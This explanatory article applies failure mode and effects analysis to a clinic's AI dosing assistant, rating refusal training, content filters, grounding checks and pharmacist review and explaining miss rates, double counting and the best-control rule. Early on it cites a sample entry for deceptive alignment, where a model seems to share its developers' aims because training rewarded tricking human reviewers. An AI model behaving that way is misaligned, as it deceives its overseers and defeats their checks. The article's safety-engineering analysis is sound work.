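# Rating layered generative AI safeguards in an FMEA: refusal training, filters, grounding checks and human review

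## The FMEA worksheet and the four safeguards it has to rate

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for listing the ways a product or process can fail and deciding which most need work. A team fills in a worksheet with at least one row for each way of failing and gives every row three scores from 1 to 10: how bad the failure would be, how often its cause arises, and how hard the failure would be to detect. *FMEA*, an overview from the American Society for Quality (ASQ), traces the method to the US military of the 1940s. Car manufacturers expect their suppliers to use it, and hospitals apply it to processes such as dispensing medicines.

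Researchers now propose FMEA for AI as well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) lists it among the techniques for advanced systems and gives a sample entry for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not, because training rewarded outputs that tricked human reviewers. The worksheet works the same way for more ordinary failures. For example, a clinic might give its nurses and doctors an AI assistant, a language model that answers their questions from the clinic's own documents, such as dosing guides and ward procedures. One possible failure is that the assistant states a wrong medicine dose.

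### One row, from left to right

| Column | What goes in it | Entry for the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the product is for, as a verb and an object | Answer staff questions from the clinic's documents |
| Failure mode | One specific way of not doing that | States a wrong medicine dose |
| Effect | What follows for the people concerned | A patient receives too much or too little of a medicine |
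| Cause | Why the failure arises | The model gives the adult dose in answer to a question about a child |
| Prevention controls | Measures that make the failure less frequent | Dosing guides with a clearly labelled table for each age group |
| Detection controls | Measures that catch the failure or its cause once it is there | Any check that stops the wrong dose before staff act on it |

People new to FMEA often confuse the worksheet's middle columns. An article in Quality Digest, a trade magazine, offers a shorthand in which the effect is what happens that should not, the failure mode is how it happens, and the cause is why. "Patient harmed" is an effect, and "model used the wrong table" is a cause. The distinction matters because one failure mode usually has several causes. Besides using the wrong table, the assistant might quote a guide that the clinic has since replaced, or drop a decimal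 point. Each cause needs its own line, since a measure that works against one may do nothing against another.

The team then assigns three scores. Severity (S) rates the effect of the failure, and if there are several effects, the team scores the worst. A check on the assistant's answers does not change S, because a wrong dose that gets past the check harms the patient just as much. Occurrence (O) rates how often the cause arises with the existing prevention controls in place. Detection (D) rates how poorly the detection controls catch the failure, so a higher D is worse.

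D assumes the failure has already happened. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017) has teams score the chance that nobody will detect the failure "if it does occur". If the failure is a wrong dose, D rates whether anything stops it once it is in the answer. AHRQ's *Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, a definition from the US agency for healthcare quality, adds that detection matters because it lets someone correct the error before it causes harm. An assistant that gets a dose wrong once a year, with nobody checking, has a low O and a D of 10. Lowering D because the failure is rare would count its rarity twice, since O already reflects it.

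The direction of the detection scale also causes confusion. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement labels its column "Likelihood of Detection", but a 10 means that detection is least likely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* rates detection of deceptive alignment as "Extremely Low", which describes the ability to detect it and would translate into a D near 10. Before relying on any number in a finished worksheet, a reviewer should check which way the team read the column.

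On the printed form, each score sits beside the entry it rates. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019), training slides from a US consulting firm, shows the order as function, effect, S, failure mode, cause, prevention control, O, detection control, D. The box after D holds the row's overall priority, and the method for setting it has changed.

### From the risk priority number to action priority

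For decades, teams multiplied the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN), S × O × D, which runs from 1 to 1,000. They started with the rows with the highest RPNs.

S, O and D are rankings, but multiplying them treats a point of one as interchangeable with a point of another. Quality Digest describes two failures that both score 240, though few people would call them equally urgent. The first (S = 10, O = 8, D = 3) has common causes, and checks catch nearly all of the bad items, but those that escape can kill a customer. The second (S = 3, O = 8, D = 10) is a frequent annoyance that nobody catches.

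Cut-off values make this worse. The US car industry's 2008 manual, which Omnex quotes, rejects any RPN threshold for deciding whether a row needs action, but ASQ's worked example of a tablet-packaging line still treats any RPN below 125 as acceptable. The detection column can also have no effect on the ranking, as in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's example on dispensing medicines in a hospital, where all eight rows have a D of 5. A team that cannot decide how to score detection may well do the same and give every row a middling number.

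In 2019 the US and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that drops the multiplication of ratings. *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a brochure from VDA's quality centre (VDA QMC), and AIAG's *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis* both state that a new measure, action priority (AP), replaces the RPN. AIAG names General Motors, Ford, BMW and Volkswagen among the companies that accept the handbook. The engineering society SAE International followed when it revised its own standard, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)* (2021).

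AP involves no arithmetic. The team looks up its S, O and D in a table that covers all 1,000 combinations and reads off High, Medium or Low. This is the part of the table for the gravest failures, those with a severity of 9 or 10, as Omnex (2019) reproduces it in its slides on process FMEA:

| Occurrence | D 1 | D 2–4 | D 5–6 | D 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| 2–3 | Low | Low | Medium | High |
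| 4–5 | Medium | High | High | High |
| 6–10 | High | High | High | High |

The labels grade the need for action, not the size of the risk. At High, the team must either find a way to improve its controls or document why the current ones are adequate. At Medium it should do one of these, and at Low it may.

For these severities, D changes the priority only when O is between 2 and 5. When O is higher, the priority is High however good the checks are. Quality Digest describes a factory where workers sometimes clamped a part askew before drilling it. The factory wired the clamp so that the drill would not start unless the part touched all three reference points. That cut D from about 8 to 2 and the mounting errors disappeared, but with S at 7 and O at 8 the priority stayed High. The article considers this sound because the table gives prevention more weight than detection and workers still had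 to stop and reposition parts. The result is awkward for AI products, whose builders often find it easier to add another check than to make the model err less.

A team that uses the table for an AI product will also have to rewrite parts of the scales that feed it. The handbook's severity scale refers to vehicles and scrapped production runs, and its detection scale depends on how proven an inspection method is. Omnex advises any organisation that changes the S, O or D scales to review the AP table as well, and to change it if necessary.

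### Four safeguards against one wrong dose

The clinic's assistant has four safeguards, a fairly common combination in generative AI products. They take different inputs, act at different times and produce different outputs.

In refusal training, developers train the model on examples until it declines certain kinds of request, so the safeguard is part of the model and not a separate component. It responds to the request, the rest of the conversation and any documents the system has supplied. It takes effect while the model is writing and produces either a refusal or an ordinary answer, with no score or alert. In the clinic, it would matter when a nurse asks about a medicine that the dosing guides do not cover. A suitably trained model declines to name a dose and refers the nurse to the pharmacist, while a model without that training may supply a plausible figure.

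A content filter is a separate component that blocks text of a given kind, using fixed rules, a small statistical classifier or another language model. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such filters, describes some that check the user's input before it reaches the model, others that check the output before the user sees it, and a few that read the model's internal state in between. The filter either allows the text or blocks it, in which case the system substitutes a stock reply. *Output guardrails* (2024), a design record for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, documents a filter that uses a language model. The team did not think better prompts could fix the problem answers that testers had provoked, so it added a second model call to check each answer after the assistant writes it. It combined several checks in one prompt to save time and money, and accepted that this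 would make the verdicts less transparent.

A filter that blocks abusive language will pass a tenfold overdose, because a wrong dose looks like any other polite sentence about medicine. The clinic's filter belongs in this row only if someone has set it up to check doses, for example with a rule that blocks any dose above a set maximum for the medicine.

After the model has written an answer, a grounding check compares it, usually claim by claim, with the documents it was supposed to be based on. The check returns a score or a verdict of supported or unsupported, and the system can then withhold the answer, have the model try again or attach a warning. This is the most obviously relevant safeguard for the clinic, since a dose that appears nowhere in the dosing guide should fail the comparison. But the check doesn't test whether the guide is correct, so an answer that faithfully copies an out-of-date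 guide will pass.

In human review, a person checks the answer before it is used. In the clinic, a pharmacist reads any answer that contains a dose and approves, edits or rejects it before it goes to the member of staff who asked. The pharmacist sees the question, the draft and, if the screen shows it, the source passage. Unlike the automatic checks, a pharmacist can use knowledge from outside the documents and can correct an answer instead of only blocking it. How often pharmacists do this depends on their time, their workload and how much they trust the assistant.

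### Misses and false alarms

Comparing such different safeguards requires common measures, and an invented example shows the two that matter. In it, someone who knows the right answers checks 200 answers from an assistant and finds 20 wrong. An automatic check has flagged 15 of those 20, and also 9 of the 180 correct ones.

| | Check flags it | Check lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 15 | 5 | 20 |
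| Correct answers | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The miss rate is the share of actual failures that the check lets through (5 out of 20, or 25%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags (9 out of 180, or 5%). Wang and colleagues call these the "pass guardrail rate", for harmful content that gets past a filter, and the "false positive rate", for harmless queries that it blocks.

D rates how well a check catches failures that have already happened, so it should be based on the miss rate, which is the 5 misses divided by the 20 wrong answers, or 25%. Dividing the misses by all 200 answers gives 2.5%, but that figure also depends on how often the model is wrong, which belongs in O. If the developers improve the model until only 4 answers in 200 are wrong, and the check still misses a quarter of them, the 2.5% falls to 0.5% although the check is no better than before.

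The row has no box for the false-alarm rate. A filter that blocked every answer would miss nothing and earn the best possible D, but it would make the assistant useless. *Output guardrails*, from the GOV.UK Chat team, singles out false positives as the thing to watch in live use and accepts some misses because the pilot was closed. A clinic could hardly accept misses on doses, but it can give false alarms their own row, with "withholds a correct answer" as the failure mode, so that the worksheet also reflects the drawback of a strict filter.

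### Four safeguards and one box

All four safeguards can keep a wrong dose from reaching a patient, but the FMEA row has room for only one detection rating (D). Under the handbook's convention, the team enters the rating of its most effective detection control and gives the others no credit. An engineer who has measured a miss rate for each safeguard will want to multiply the rates, which credits all four and gives a far lower result. A stricter colleague might rate only the filters and grounding checks, arguing that refusal training is not detection and that nobody has tested the pharmacist. These methods can produce D ratings several points apart for the same clinic and safeguards. For a failure with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 2 or 3, a D of 4 gives a Low action priority and a D of 7 gives a High one, so the choice of method can determine whether the clinic has to do anything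 about wrong doses.

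## Deciding which column each safeguard belongs in

The clinic's row has one column for prevention controls, which change the occurrence rating (O), and another for detection controls, which change the detection rating (D). Omnex's *Process Flow, PFMEA and Control Plans* (2019) says prevention controls "only affect occurrence". The team therefore has to sort its four safeguards into these columns before rating them. This gives five entries, because the content filter can be an input filter, which checks the nurse's question, or an output filter, which checks the model's answer.

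Johnson's *FMECA*, a set of slides drawing on car-industry material, sorts controls more finely, into three types. The first type stops the cause or the failure from occurring, or makes it rarer. The second detects the cause and leads to a correction. The third detects the failure before it reaches the customer, who may be whoever handles the item next. In the clinic, the customer is the nurse who asked the question. The modern form puts the first type under prevention and the other two under detection.

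### Prevention or detection

Refusal training belongs in the prevention column because it makes the model less likely to invent a dose for a medicine that the guides do not cover. When the model declines, it produces no wrong dose for other safeguards to detect.

An Omnex factory example lists operator training as a prevention control for one cause of a badly seated screw, a worker holding the power tool at an angle. Refusal training is a similar control, applied to the model instead of a worker. Omnex's occurrence scale separates behavioural controls, which rely on people following their training, from technical ones, such as a fixture that will not accept a part upside down. Only a technical control that makes the failure physically impossible gets an O of 1. Refusal training is closer to a behavioural control, so it does not qualify for that rating. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*,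 Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) similarly argue that alignment training may reduce failures in AI agents, but that dependable operation also needs controls outside the model.

A reasonable objection to this placement is that the model has to recognize that a question falls outside the guides before it can decline, and Omnex tells teams to put controls that work by detecting a cause in the detection column. An input filter with a list of covered medicines does much the same thing, and it goes in that column.

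The filter classifies every question, so the team can compare its results with the questions that really were outside the guides and calculate a miss rate. Refusal training produces no separate result to check. The team sees only what the model wrote, and any count of wrong doses in that output already reflects the training. A workable rule is to put safeguards that change what the model writes under occurrence (O), and safeguards outside the model that inspect text under detection (D).

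| Safeguard | What it does to a wrong dose | Column | Rating it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Makes the model write one less often | Prevention | O |
| Input filter | Detects a cause, such as a question outside the guides | Detection | D |
| Output filter | Detects the wrong dose in the draft | Detection | D |
| Grounding check | Detects a dose that the guides do not support | Detection | D |
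| Human review | Detects the wrong dose, and can correct it | Detection | D |

The input filter belongs under detection (D), though this is the most debatable placement. The cause has already arisen by the time the filter blocks a question, which fits Omnex's category of mistake-proofing that detects an error before it results in a defect. The argument for occurrence (O) is that a question that never reaches the model cannot produce a wrong answer. A team that prefers to count the filter under O can do so, as long as it leaves the filter out of D.

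One device can sometimes belong in both columns. Omnex's screw example lists an angle sensor under prevention and again under detection, where it keeps a bad part locked in the fixture. That is defensible if the sensor does two separate jobs and the team has evidence for each. A grounding check can also affect both ratings when developers use its verdicts as training examples. The improved model lowers O, and the check still counts toward D because it runs on every answer.

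### Design form or process form

Whether a check on live answers counts as detection depends on the type of FMEA. A design FMEA analyses a product's design, and a process FMEA analyses how an organisation makes each item.

In a design FMEA, D covers tests done before release. Omnex's *AIAG VDA DFMEA for Practitioners* (2019) defines it as how reliably a control demonstrates the cause or the failure before the item goes into production. For the clinic, that would mean asking the assistant several hundred dosing questions with known answers before it goes live. Only proven tests done early enough to change the production tools can rate 4 or better, so a test in the week before launch, with no time left to fix the model, rates worse than the same test two months earlier. A grounding check that runs in daily use counts here as part of the product, and the tests have to show whether it works.

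A process FMEA suits live checks better. VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment AIAG and VDA* (2018), a set of slides on the draft handbook, has teams rate the detection activities done before the product ships. If each answer is treated as a manufactured item, it ships when it appears on the nurse's screen, so the output filter, the grounding check and the pharmacist's review are inspections before shipping.

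The analogy can mislead in two ways. First, many assistants display an answer word by word as the model writes it. If the grounding check runs only once the text is complete, the nurse may already have read the dose, and the check is no longer an inspection before shipment. The clinic has to hold the answer back until the check finishes. Second, Omnex recommends assuming in a process FMEA that incoming parts and materials are correct. An assistant's materials are the question and the dosing guides, so a team following that advice would leave out-of-date guides off the worksheet. Omnex allows exceptions where past data show that incoming parts are defective, and a clinic that revises its guides every year has good reason to make one.

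The finished row doesn't show which meaning of D the team used. Omnex prints the same action priority table for design and process FMEAs, so a D of 3 leads to the same cell on either form. A clinic with excellent testing before launch but no live checks could have a D of 3 on a design form and would have a D of 10 on a process form.

### The supplement for monitoring in use

The 2019 handbook added a third form, the supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR), for products that detect their own faults while the customer is using them. SAE International also included it in its 2021 standard. FMEA-MSR replaces occurrence (O) with frequency (F), which rates how often the cause arises in the field, and detection (D) with monitoring (M), which rates how well the system or its user detects the fault and responds in time. ReliaSoft's software guide, *Supplemental FMEA for Monitoring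 and System Response (FMEA-MSR)*, likewise describes O and D as ratings of the product before release and F and M as ratings of it in operation.

The table below condenses both scales from the November 2018 draft that VDA QMC presented. The original wording refers to drivers and the design life of a vehicle.

| Rating | Frequency (F): how often the cause arises in use | Monitoring (M): detection and response in use |
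|---|---|---|
| 10 | Unknown, or known to be unacceptably high | None, or too late to prevent harm |
| 9 | Likely | Almost never detects the fault |
| 8 | Often | Detects it in very few conditions |
| 7 | Frequently | Low probability of detecting it or responding in time |
| 6 | Somewhat frequently | Works in many conditions |
| 5 | Occasionally | Works in very many conditions |
| 4 | Rarely | Works in most conditions |
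| 3 | Isolated cases expected | Automatic, with a high probability of a timely response |
| 2 | Well below the acceptable level, isolated cases possible | Automatic, and always works in all relevant conditions |
| 1 | Cannot occur, or well below the acceptable level, with reasons on file | Automatic, and always works in any condition |

A new assistant with no record in use starts with an F of 10, because nobody knows the frequency yet. The M scale rates the response as well as the detection. In their corrections to the published handbook, AIAG & VDA (2020) state that M is 10 if monitoring and response do not both occur within the "Fault Tolerant Time Interval", which is the shortest time a malfunction can last before it causes harm if no safeguard acts. In the clinic, this interval runs from when the wrong dose appears to when a nurse gives it, which may be a few minutes. A pharmacist who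 reads the assistant's log the next morning would find the error too late, so that review would still be rated an M of 10.

Other scales rate late checks more favorably. Accendo Reliability (2018) published an example detection scale, rewritten for products in service, that gives planned, periodic offline monitoring a 6 or a 7. The pharmacist's log review fits that description. It is useful for finding patterns and fixing the guides, but it does not help a patient who has already had the wrong dose, so M is the better guide for this row.

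In FMEA-MSR, a team also records two effects for the same cause, one without a successful response and one with it. If nothing stops the clinic's wrong dose, a patient receives too much medicine, with a severity of 10. If the grounding check withholds the answer and refers the nurse to the pharmacist, the effect is a short delay, with a severity of perhaps 3.

According to ReliaSoft's *FMEA > MSR*, the handbook's logic allows the team to enter the lower severity of 3 only when M is 1. At any other M, the team uses the original severity, since the fault may still get through. Ansys, another software maker, describes the same special case for M = 1. A grounding check that misses even one wrong dose in a thousand does not qualify, so S stays at 10. A fixed rule might qualify for a narrow failure, for example if the software could not display a dose above the medicine's maximum, but it would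 not prevent a dose that was too low.

*Methods for Analyzing Severity Mitigation in FMEA* (2017) compares approaches by whether they capture three situations: a failure occurs and the mechanism acts, a failure occurs and the mechanism does not act, and the mechanism acts when no failure has occurred. The same test is useful for any form that includes such mechanisms. The clinic's wrong-dose row covers the first two situations, but the third, a false alarm, needs its own row.

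Which form suits a deployed assistant depends mainly on when its checks act:

- The design form suits a developer, or a clinic choosing a product, that has to decide whether the assistant is ready for release.
- The process form suits an assistant whose answers wait for the checks before anyone sees them.
- FMEA-MSR suits an assistant that shows answers at once or takes actions itself, such as changing the setting on an infusion pump, with a monitor that can step in.

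Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* describes FMEA-MSR as a supplement to a design FMEA that is unnecessary for designs without monitoring and response components. Using it therefore adds a second worksheet. It has its own action priority table, and ratings do not carry over. In the 2018 draft, a severity of 10 with an F of 3 and an M of 4 gives High, while the same severity with an O of 3 and a D of 4 gives Low on the process form. The clinic's assistant holds each answer until the checks and the pharmacist have finished, so the process form fits it best.

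### Counting refusals twice

Once a team has put refusal training under prevention, it can still let the same refusals into D by accident. An invented example shows how. A clinic puts 1,000 questions to its assistant about medicines that the guides do not cover. Before refusal training, the model made up a dose for every one of them. After training, the results look like this:

| Outcome | Questions |
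|---|---|
| Model declines to give a dose | 800 |
| Model makes up a dose, and the grounding check stops it | 150 |
| Model makes up a dose, and it passes the check | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 |

The model now makes up 200 doses per 1,000 questions, which is the evidence for O. The grounding check misses 50 of those 200, so the evidence for D is its 25% miss rate. Multiplying the two correctly gives the 50 wrong doses per 1,000 questions that got through.

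Counting refusal training in both O and D understates the risk. Suppose the model still makes up 200 doses in 1,000 questions after refusal training, and the check misses 25% of them. An engineer who treats the training as another layer with a 20% miss rate would multiply the two rates and base D on a joint miss rate of 5%. But O already reflects the 200 made-up doses, so the row would imply that 5% of 200, or 10 wrong doses, get through. The true figure is 25% of 200, or 50.

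The 5% is the correct share of all 1,000 questions, and a team could use it if O described the model before training. But that would break the rule that prevention controls affect only O. The team would also need to know how the untrained model behaved, which a clinic that buys a finished model cannot measure.

The same error is much harder to spot when the combined rate is measured directly instead of calculated by multiplication. The clinic tests the finished product and finds that 950 of the 1,000 questions produced no made-up dose. It reports a "block rate" of 95% and derives D from the remaining 5%. But 800 of those 950 were refusals, which O already reflects, so the refusals are counted in both O and D.

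Pan and colleagues list the probability of a violation and the fraction of violations blocked before they have any outside effect as separate safety measures. In this example, those are 200 out of 1,000 and 150 out of 200. Anyone judging a worksheet can spot the mistake by asking whether a block rate covers all the test questions or only those where the model went wrong. If it covers all of them, the team needs logs of what the model wrote before the checks acted.

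Some vendors sell the model and its filters as a single service and do not provide such logs. The clinic can then base O on the wrong doses that leave the service and give D credit only to checks it runs itself, so that the vendor's filters count once, through O. Likewise, a test set full of questions the model would have declined anyway makes an input filter look more useful than it is. Checks that tend to miss the same wrong answers cause another kind of double counting, within D.

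### Which safeguard can catch which failure

A safeguard listed under detection earns credit only in rows for failures it can catch, and it can catch a failure only if that failure changes something the safeguard examines. The table applies this rule to four common failures of AI assistants. Its entries are based on what each safeguard examines, and a particular product may do better or worse.

| Safeguard | Wrong fact | Harmful request answered | Leaked personal data | Unsupported claim |
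|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training (O only) | Only where the model learns to decline questions it cannot answer | Yes, this is its usual purpose | Partly, when the request openly seeks someone's details | Only where the model learns to decline without a source |
| Input filter | No, except for questions outside the product's scope | Yes, if the request is recognisably harmful | Partly, when the request openly seeks someone's details | No |
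| Output filter | No, unless it has a rule for that fact, such as a maximum dose | Yes, for the kinds of harm it covers | Yes for fixed patterns such as patient numbers, less so for descriptions | No |
| Grounding check | Only if the documents are right and the answer departs from them | No | No | Yes |
| Human review | Yes, if the reviewer knows or looks up the fact | Yes | Only if the reviewer knows who may see the data | Yes, if the reviewer sees the source |

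The grounding check shows why the columns need separate treatment. Wrong facts and unsupported claims are easy to confuse, but an answer can be true without support in the documents, or fully supported and still wrong. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure, presents it as current and leads a technician into an error, although no single component appears to have failed. A grounding check would pass that answer, as well as a leaked diagnosis copied accurately from a patient's record, because the source documents support both.

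Even within the clinic's single failure mode, the credit depends on the cause. If the model drops a decimal point, the check can catch the error because the dose no longer matches the guide. But if the model gives the adult dose for a child, a check that looks only for the number will pass it, because the number is in the guide, though in the wrong table. The check should get credit for that cause only if it compares the dose and age group together.

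The FMEA scales already allow for this. Omnex notes that controls "must relate to the cause or failure mode", and its design scale gives a 9 to a test that was not designed to detect the failure in question. Suppose the clinic's filter for abusive language misses 10% of abusive messages. It misses every wrong dose, so adding it to a grounding check that misses 25% of them leaves the combined miss rate at 25%. A team that used the 10% from the vendor's brochure would get 2.5% and wrongly credit the filter with a tenfold improvement.

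Published AI worksheets need the same sorting before a team copies from them. Pan and colleagues rightly list different warning signs for each failure, such as missing citations for unsupported claims and attempts at destructive commands for unsafe actions, but they put all the countermeasures in one column. For unsafe actions, that column includes minimal permissions, an independent gate that checks each action, and rollback. The permissions are prevention and the gate is detection. Rollback is a response that limits the harm by undoing an action afterwards, so it belongs in neither the prevention nor the detection column on the process form.

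## Rating each safeguard and recording the best one

The clinic's wrong-dose row on the process form can list an input filter, an output filter, a grounding check and a pharmacist's review as detection controls. The team rates each one on the handbook's detection scale and enters only the best rating as D.

### The handbook's detection scale

The table below paraphrases the process scale as Omnex reproduces it.

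| D | Evidence that the method works | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No method exists | Nothing catches the failure |
| 9 | The method is unlikely to catch the failure | Someone carries out random or occasional audits |
| 8 | Not proven | A person inspects, by eye or with a hand gauge, and should catch the failure or its cause |
| 7 | Not proven | A machine inspects, for example with a warning light, and should catch the failure or its cause |
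| 6 | Proven on this process or a comparable one | A person inspects and will catch the failure or its cause |
| 5 | Proven on this process or a comparable one | A machine inspects, gives a warning and will catch the failure or its cause |
| 4 | Proven on this process or an identical one | A machine catches the failure at a later step and automatically keeps the item from leaving |
| 3 | Proven on this process or an identical one | A machine catches the failure at the step where it arises and automatically keeps the item from leaving |
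| 2 | Proven | A machine catches the cause, so the failure never arises |
| 1 | Proven to catch it every time | The method always catches the failure or its cause, or the failure is physically impossible |

A method counts as proven when the plant has experience with it and it has performed acceptably in a gauge study, which measures how much readings vary when people measure the same part repeatedly. The equivalent for an AI check is to run it several times on the same answers to see whether its results change, as they can when the check is itself a language model. For human review, two pharmacists can judge the same answers separately. The scale doesn't specify how many failures a proven method may miss, so each team has to set its own limit.

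The slides date from September 2019, before AIAG (2020) issued corrections to the handbook. The corrections did not change the process detection scale, but they replaced the entry for a 7 on the design scale. That entry originally described a proven test that comes too late and now describes an unproven test that comes in time. Anyone judging a design worksheet with a detection rating of 7 should check which printing the team used.

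Most steps on the process scale have no effect on the action priority. The table for the most severe failures groups D into four bands, and at lower severities the priority also changes with D only at the boundaries between those bands, which fall between 1 and 2, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. A D of 1 requires certainty. The boundary between 4 and 5 separates machines that hold the item back automatically from checks that only give a warning or depend on a person, and the boundary between 6 and 7 separates proven methods from unproven ones.

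A team therefore gains nothing by debating whether a new check deserves a 7 or an 8. Adding an untested grounding check, with a D of 7, leaves the row at the same priority as having no check, with a D of 10, but testing the check can change the priority.

### Rating a filter, a grounding check and a reviewer

The scale refers to parts and plants, but Omnex's table has an empty column for a company's own examples. A clinic can use that column to record what each rating means for an AI assistant. For the assistant, the step where the failure arises is the one where the model writes its answer and the software holds it.

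An output filter that flags any dose above a set maximum rates 7 when the clinic first installs it, because it is a machine-based method with no record there. Good results from a similar hospital might justify a 5, but good results on abusive language would not. The rating can fall to 3 once the clinic's own tests show that the filter works, provided the software withholds the answer without anyone having to act. If the software instead shows the answer under a red banner, the filter stays at 5 however accurate it is, because the nurse can still read and use the dose.

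Those ratings apply only to doses above the maximum. An adult dose given for a child may be well within the adult limit, so the same filter is rated 10 for that cause.

A grounding check's rating moves from 7 to 5 to 3 in the same way, but its evidence goes out of date more easily. The check often returns a score, and someone at the clinic sets the threshold below which the software withholds an answer. If the clinic changes that threshold, or the supplier replaces the model behind the check, the earlier test results no longer apply. A cautious team would return the rating to 7 until it has repeated the tests.

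The rating also depends heavily on the failure mode. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, describes "omission blindness" in language models that act as judges, which check what a note contains but overlook what it leaves out. The study's grading rules treat an error as critical if a competent doctor would plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safety net such as an allergy warning, so an omitted allergy can be as serious as a wrong dose. A grounding check that compares each claim in the answer with the guide has no claim to compare when a warning is missing, so the clinic might reasonably rate the check 3 for wrong doses and 9 for missing warnings.

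A pharmacist's review starts at a rating of 8 and can improve to 6 once the clinic has evidence that it works. It cannot go lower, because ratings from 5 to 2 require a machine. This limit applies however skilled the pharmacist is, even though a pharmacist can stop an answer as effectively as any filter.

The rating also depends on how many answers the pharmacist reads. The scale allows a 5 or 6 for checks on samples, which makes sense in a factory, where a worn tool may spoil every later part and a sample will reveal it. A model's wrong doses are more likely to be scattered among correct ones. A pharmacist who reads one answer in ten, chosen at random, will never see about 90% of the wrong doses, so this review is closer to the occasional audit rated 9.

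| Safeguard | New, no evidence yet | Proven, gives a warning | Proven, withholds the answer automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Grounding check | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Pharmacist reads every dose | 8 | 6 | Does not apply |

An input filter can rate even better. If it reliably blocks questions outside the guides, it catches a cause and rates a 2, but only for that cause.

### The best-control rule

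The team rates every detection control, writes each rating into that control's description, and enters the lowest rating in the D box. Omnex's rule for this last step is "Record the value with the lowest (most effective) ranking."

If a team rated its grounding check 5, its pharmacist's review 6 and a new output filter 7, it would enter "Grounding check on every dose (5); pharmacist reads every dose (6); maximum-dose filter (7)" in the detection column and record D as 5.

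Omnex's course material gives conflicting instructions for detection ratings. One exercise has trainees use the rating of the most effective control, which is the lowest number. A later exercise has them enter the "highest" index for effects, causes and controls alike. That is correct for severity, where the worst effect counts, but for detection it would select the least effective control. A D that matches the weakest control listed may result from this mix-up.

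The slides give no reason for the rule, but two features of FMEA explain it fairly well. The first is that FMEA considers failures one at a time. Omnex has teams assume that a cause leads to the failure on its own, and it leaves redundancy to fault tree analysis, a separate method for combinations of failures. AIAG's *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008) also lists fault trees as an alternative technique in an appendix. When a grounding check passes a wrong dose and the pharmacist then overlooks it, two safeguards have failed together, and an FMEA row has no place to record that.

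The ratings are also ranks, so multiplying detection ratings is as unsound as multiplying S, O and D. Multiplying the 5 and the 6 gives 30, which is off the scale. Nor can the ratings be read as miss rates. On the handbook's scale, a 5 stands for a proven machine that gives a warning, and a 3 stands for a machine that withholds the answer automatically, which this team doesn't have. An engineer who read the ratings as 50% and 60%, multiplied them to get 30% and entered a 3 would be taking credit for that missing machine. With a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 3, this would lower the action priority from Medium to Low.

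Researchers who score AI output face the same difficulty with severity. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) rates the harm potential of medical answers from 0 to 5 in six categories. It uses the highest rating as the answer's overall risk and separately reports the number of categories present, which shows when an answer has several problems without doing arithmetic on the ranks. A worksheet could treat detection similarly by putting the lowest rating in the D box and the number of other proven controls in the notes.

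### Why the rule errs on the safe side

The rule gives no credit for a second safeguard. But if the team measures all the safeguards on the same failures, the joint miss rate can never be higher than the lowest single miss rate, however the safeguards relate to each other.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose a test contains N actual failures and the team runs k safeguards on all of them. Let M₁ be the set of failures that safeguard 1 misses, M₂ the set that safeguard 2 misses, and so on, and let m₁, m₂ and the rest be the miss rates, so that m₁ = |M₁| / N. A failure gets through only if every safeguard misses it, which means it belongs to all the sets at once. The failures that get through are therefore a part of M₁, and equally a part of every other set, so there cannot be more of them than there are in the smallest set. Dividing by N gives:

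joint miss rate = |M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ … ∩ Mₖ| / N ≤ min(m₁, m₂, …, mₖ)

For example, suppose a test contains 100 wrong doses. The grounding check misses 25 of them and the pharmacist misses 30. If the pharmacist's 30 include all 25 that the check missed, the review stops none of those and 25 wrong doses get through. If they miss none of the same doses, none get through. The actual number is between 0 and 25, and crediting only the grounding check assumes the worst case.

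Three conditions hold this up, and AI products can break all of them.

- The miss rates must come from the same cases. A vendor may report that its filter misses 10% of errors in an easy test set, while the clinic's grounding check misses 25% of the clinic's own. The filter might miss 60% of the clinic's errors, and then up to 25% could get through. Taking the 10% as the upper limit would be wrong.
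- Each safeguard must be able to stop an answer by itself. Suppose the grounding check misses 25 of 100 wrong doses and blocks the other 75, but a pharmacist can release blocked answers and mistakenly releases 20. Then 45 get through, which is more than the check would have missed alone. Software that blocks an answer only when two checks agree has the same problem, since either check can then let a failure through.
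- The safeguards must perform in the stack as they did in the test. A pharmacist who works more quickly because a filter has already looked at the answers may miss more than in a trial without the filter.

The proof concerns the lowest miss rate, but the rule records the lowest rating in the worksheet. The same safeguard has both if ratings rise with miss rates. On the handbook's scale they might not, because a machine that stops the item can get a lower rating than a person who misses fewer failures.

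### What one number hides

The drawback of the rule is that D falls only when a control is rated lower than the current best, so it doesn't reflect improvements to the backups. In the example with ratings of 5, 6 and 7, the team could improve the output filter from 7 to 5, and D would still be 5. Hiring a second pharmacist wouldn't change D either.

Removing a safeguard can also leave the rating unchanged, which is more dangerous. Suppose the grounding check misses 25 of every 100 wrong doses and the pharmacist catches 17 of those, so 8 get through. If the clinic then ends the pharmacist's review to save money, 25 get through, about three times as many. D remains 5, and with a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 3, the priority remains Medium. A manager who looks only at the worksheet's ratings will conclude that the review was a waste of money.

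So the rule understates the protection a product has today, but it doesn't show when that protection shrinks. For a wrong dose, the second weakness is probably more serious, because a team could remove a useful check without noticing and put patients at risk, whereas understating protection leads to some unnecessary work.

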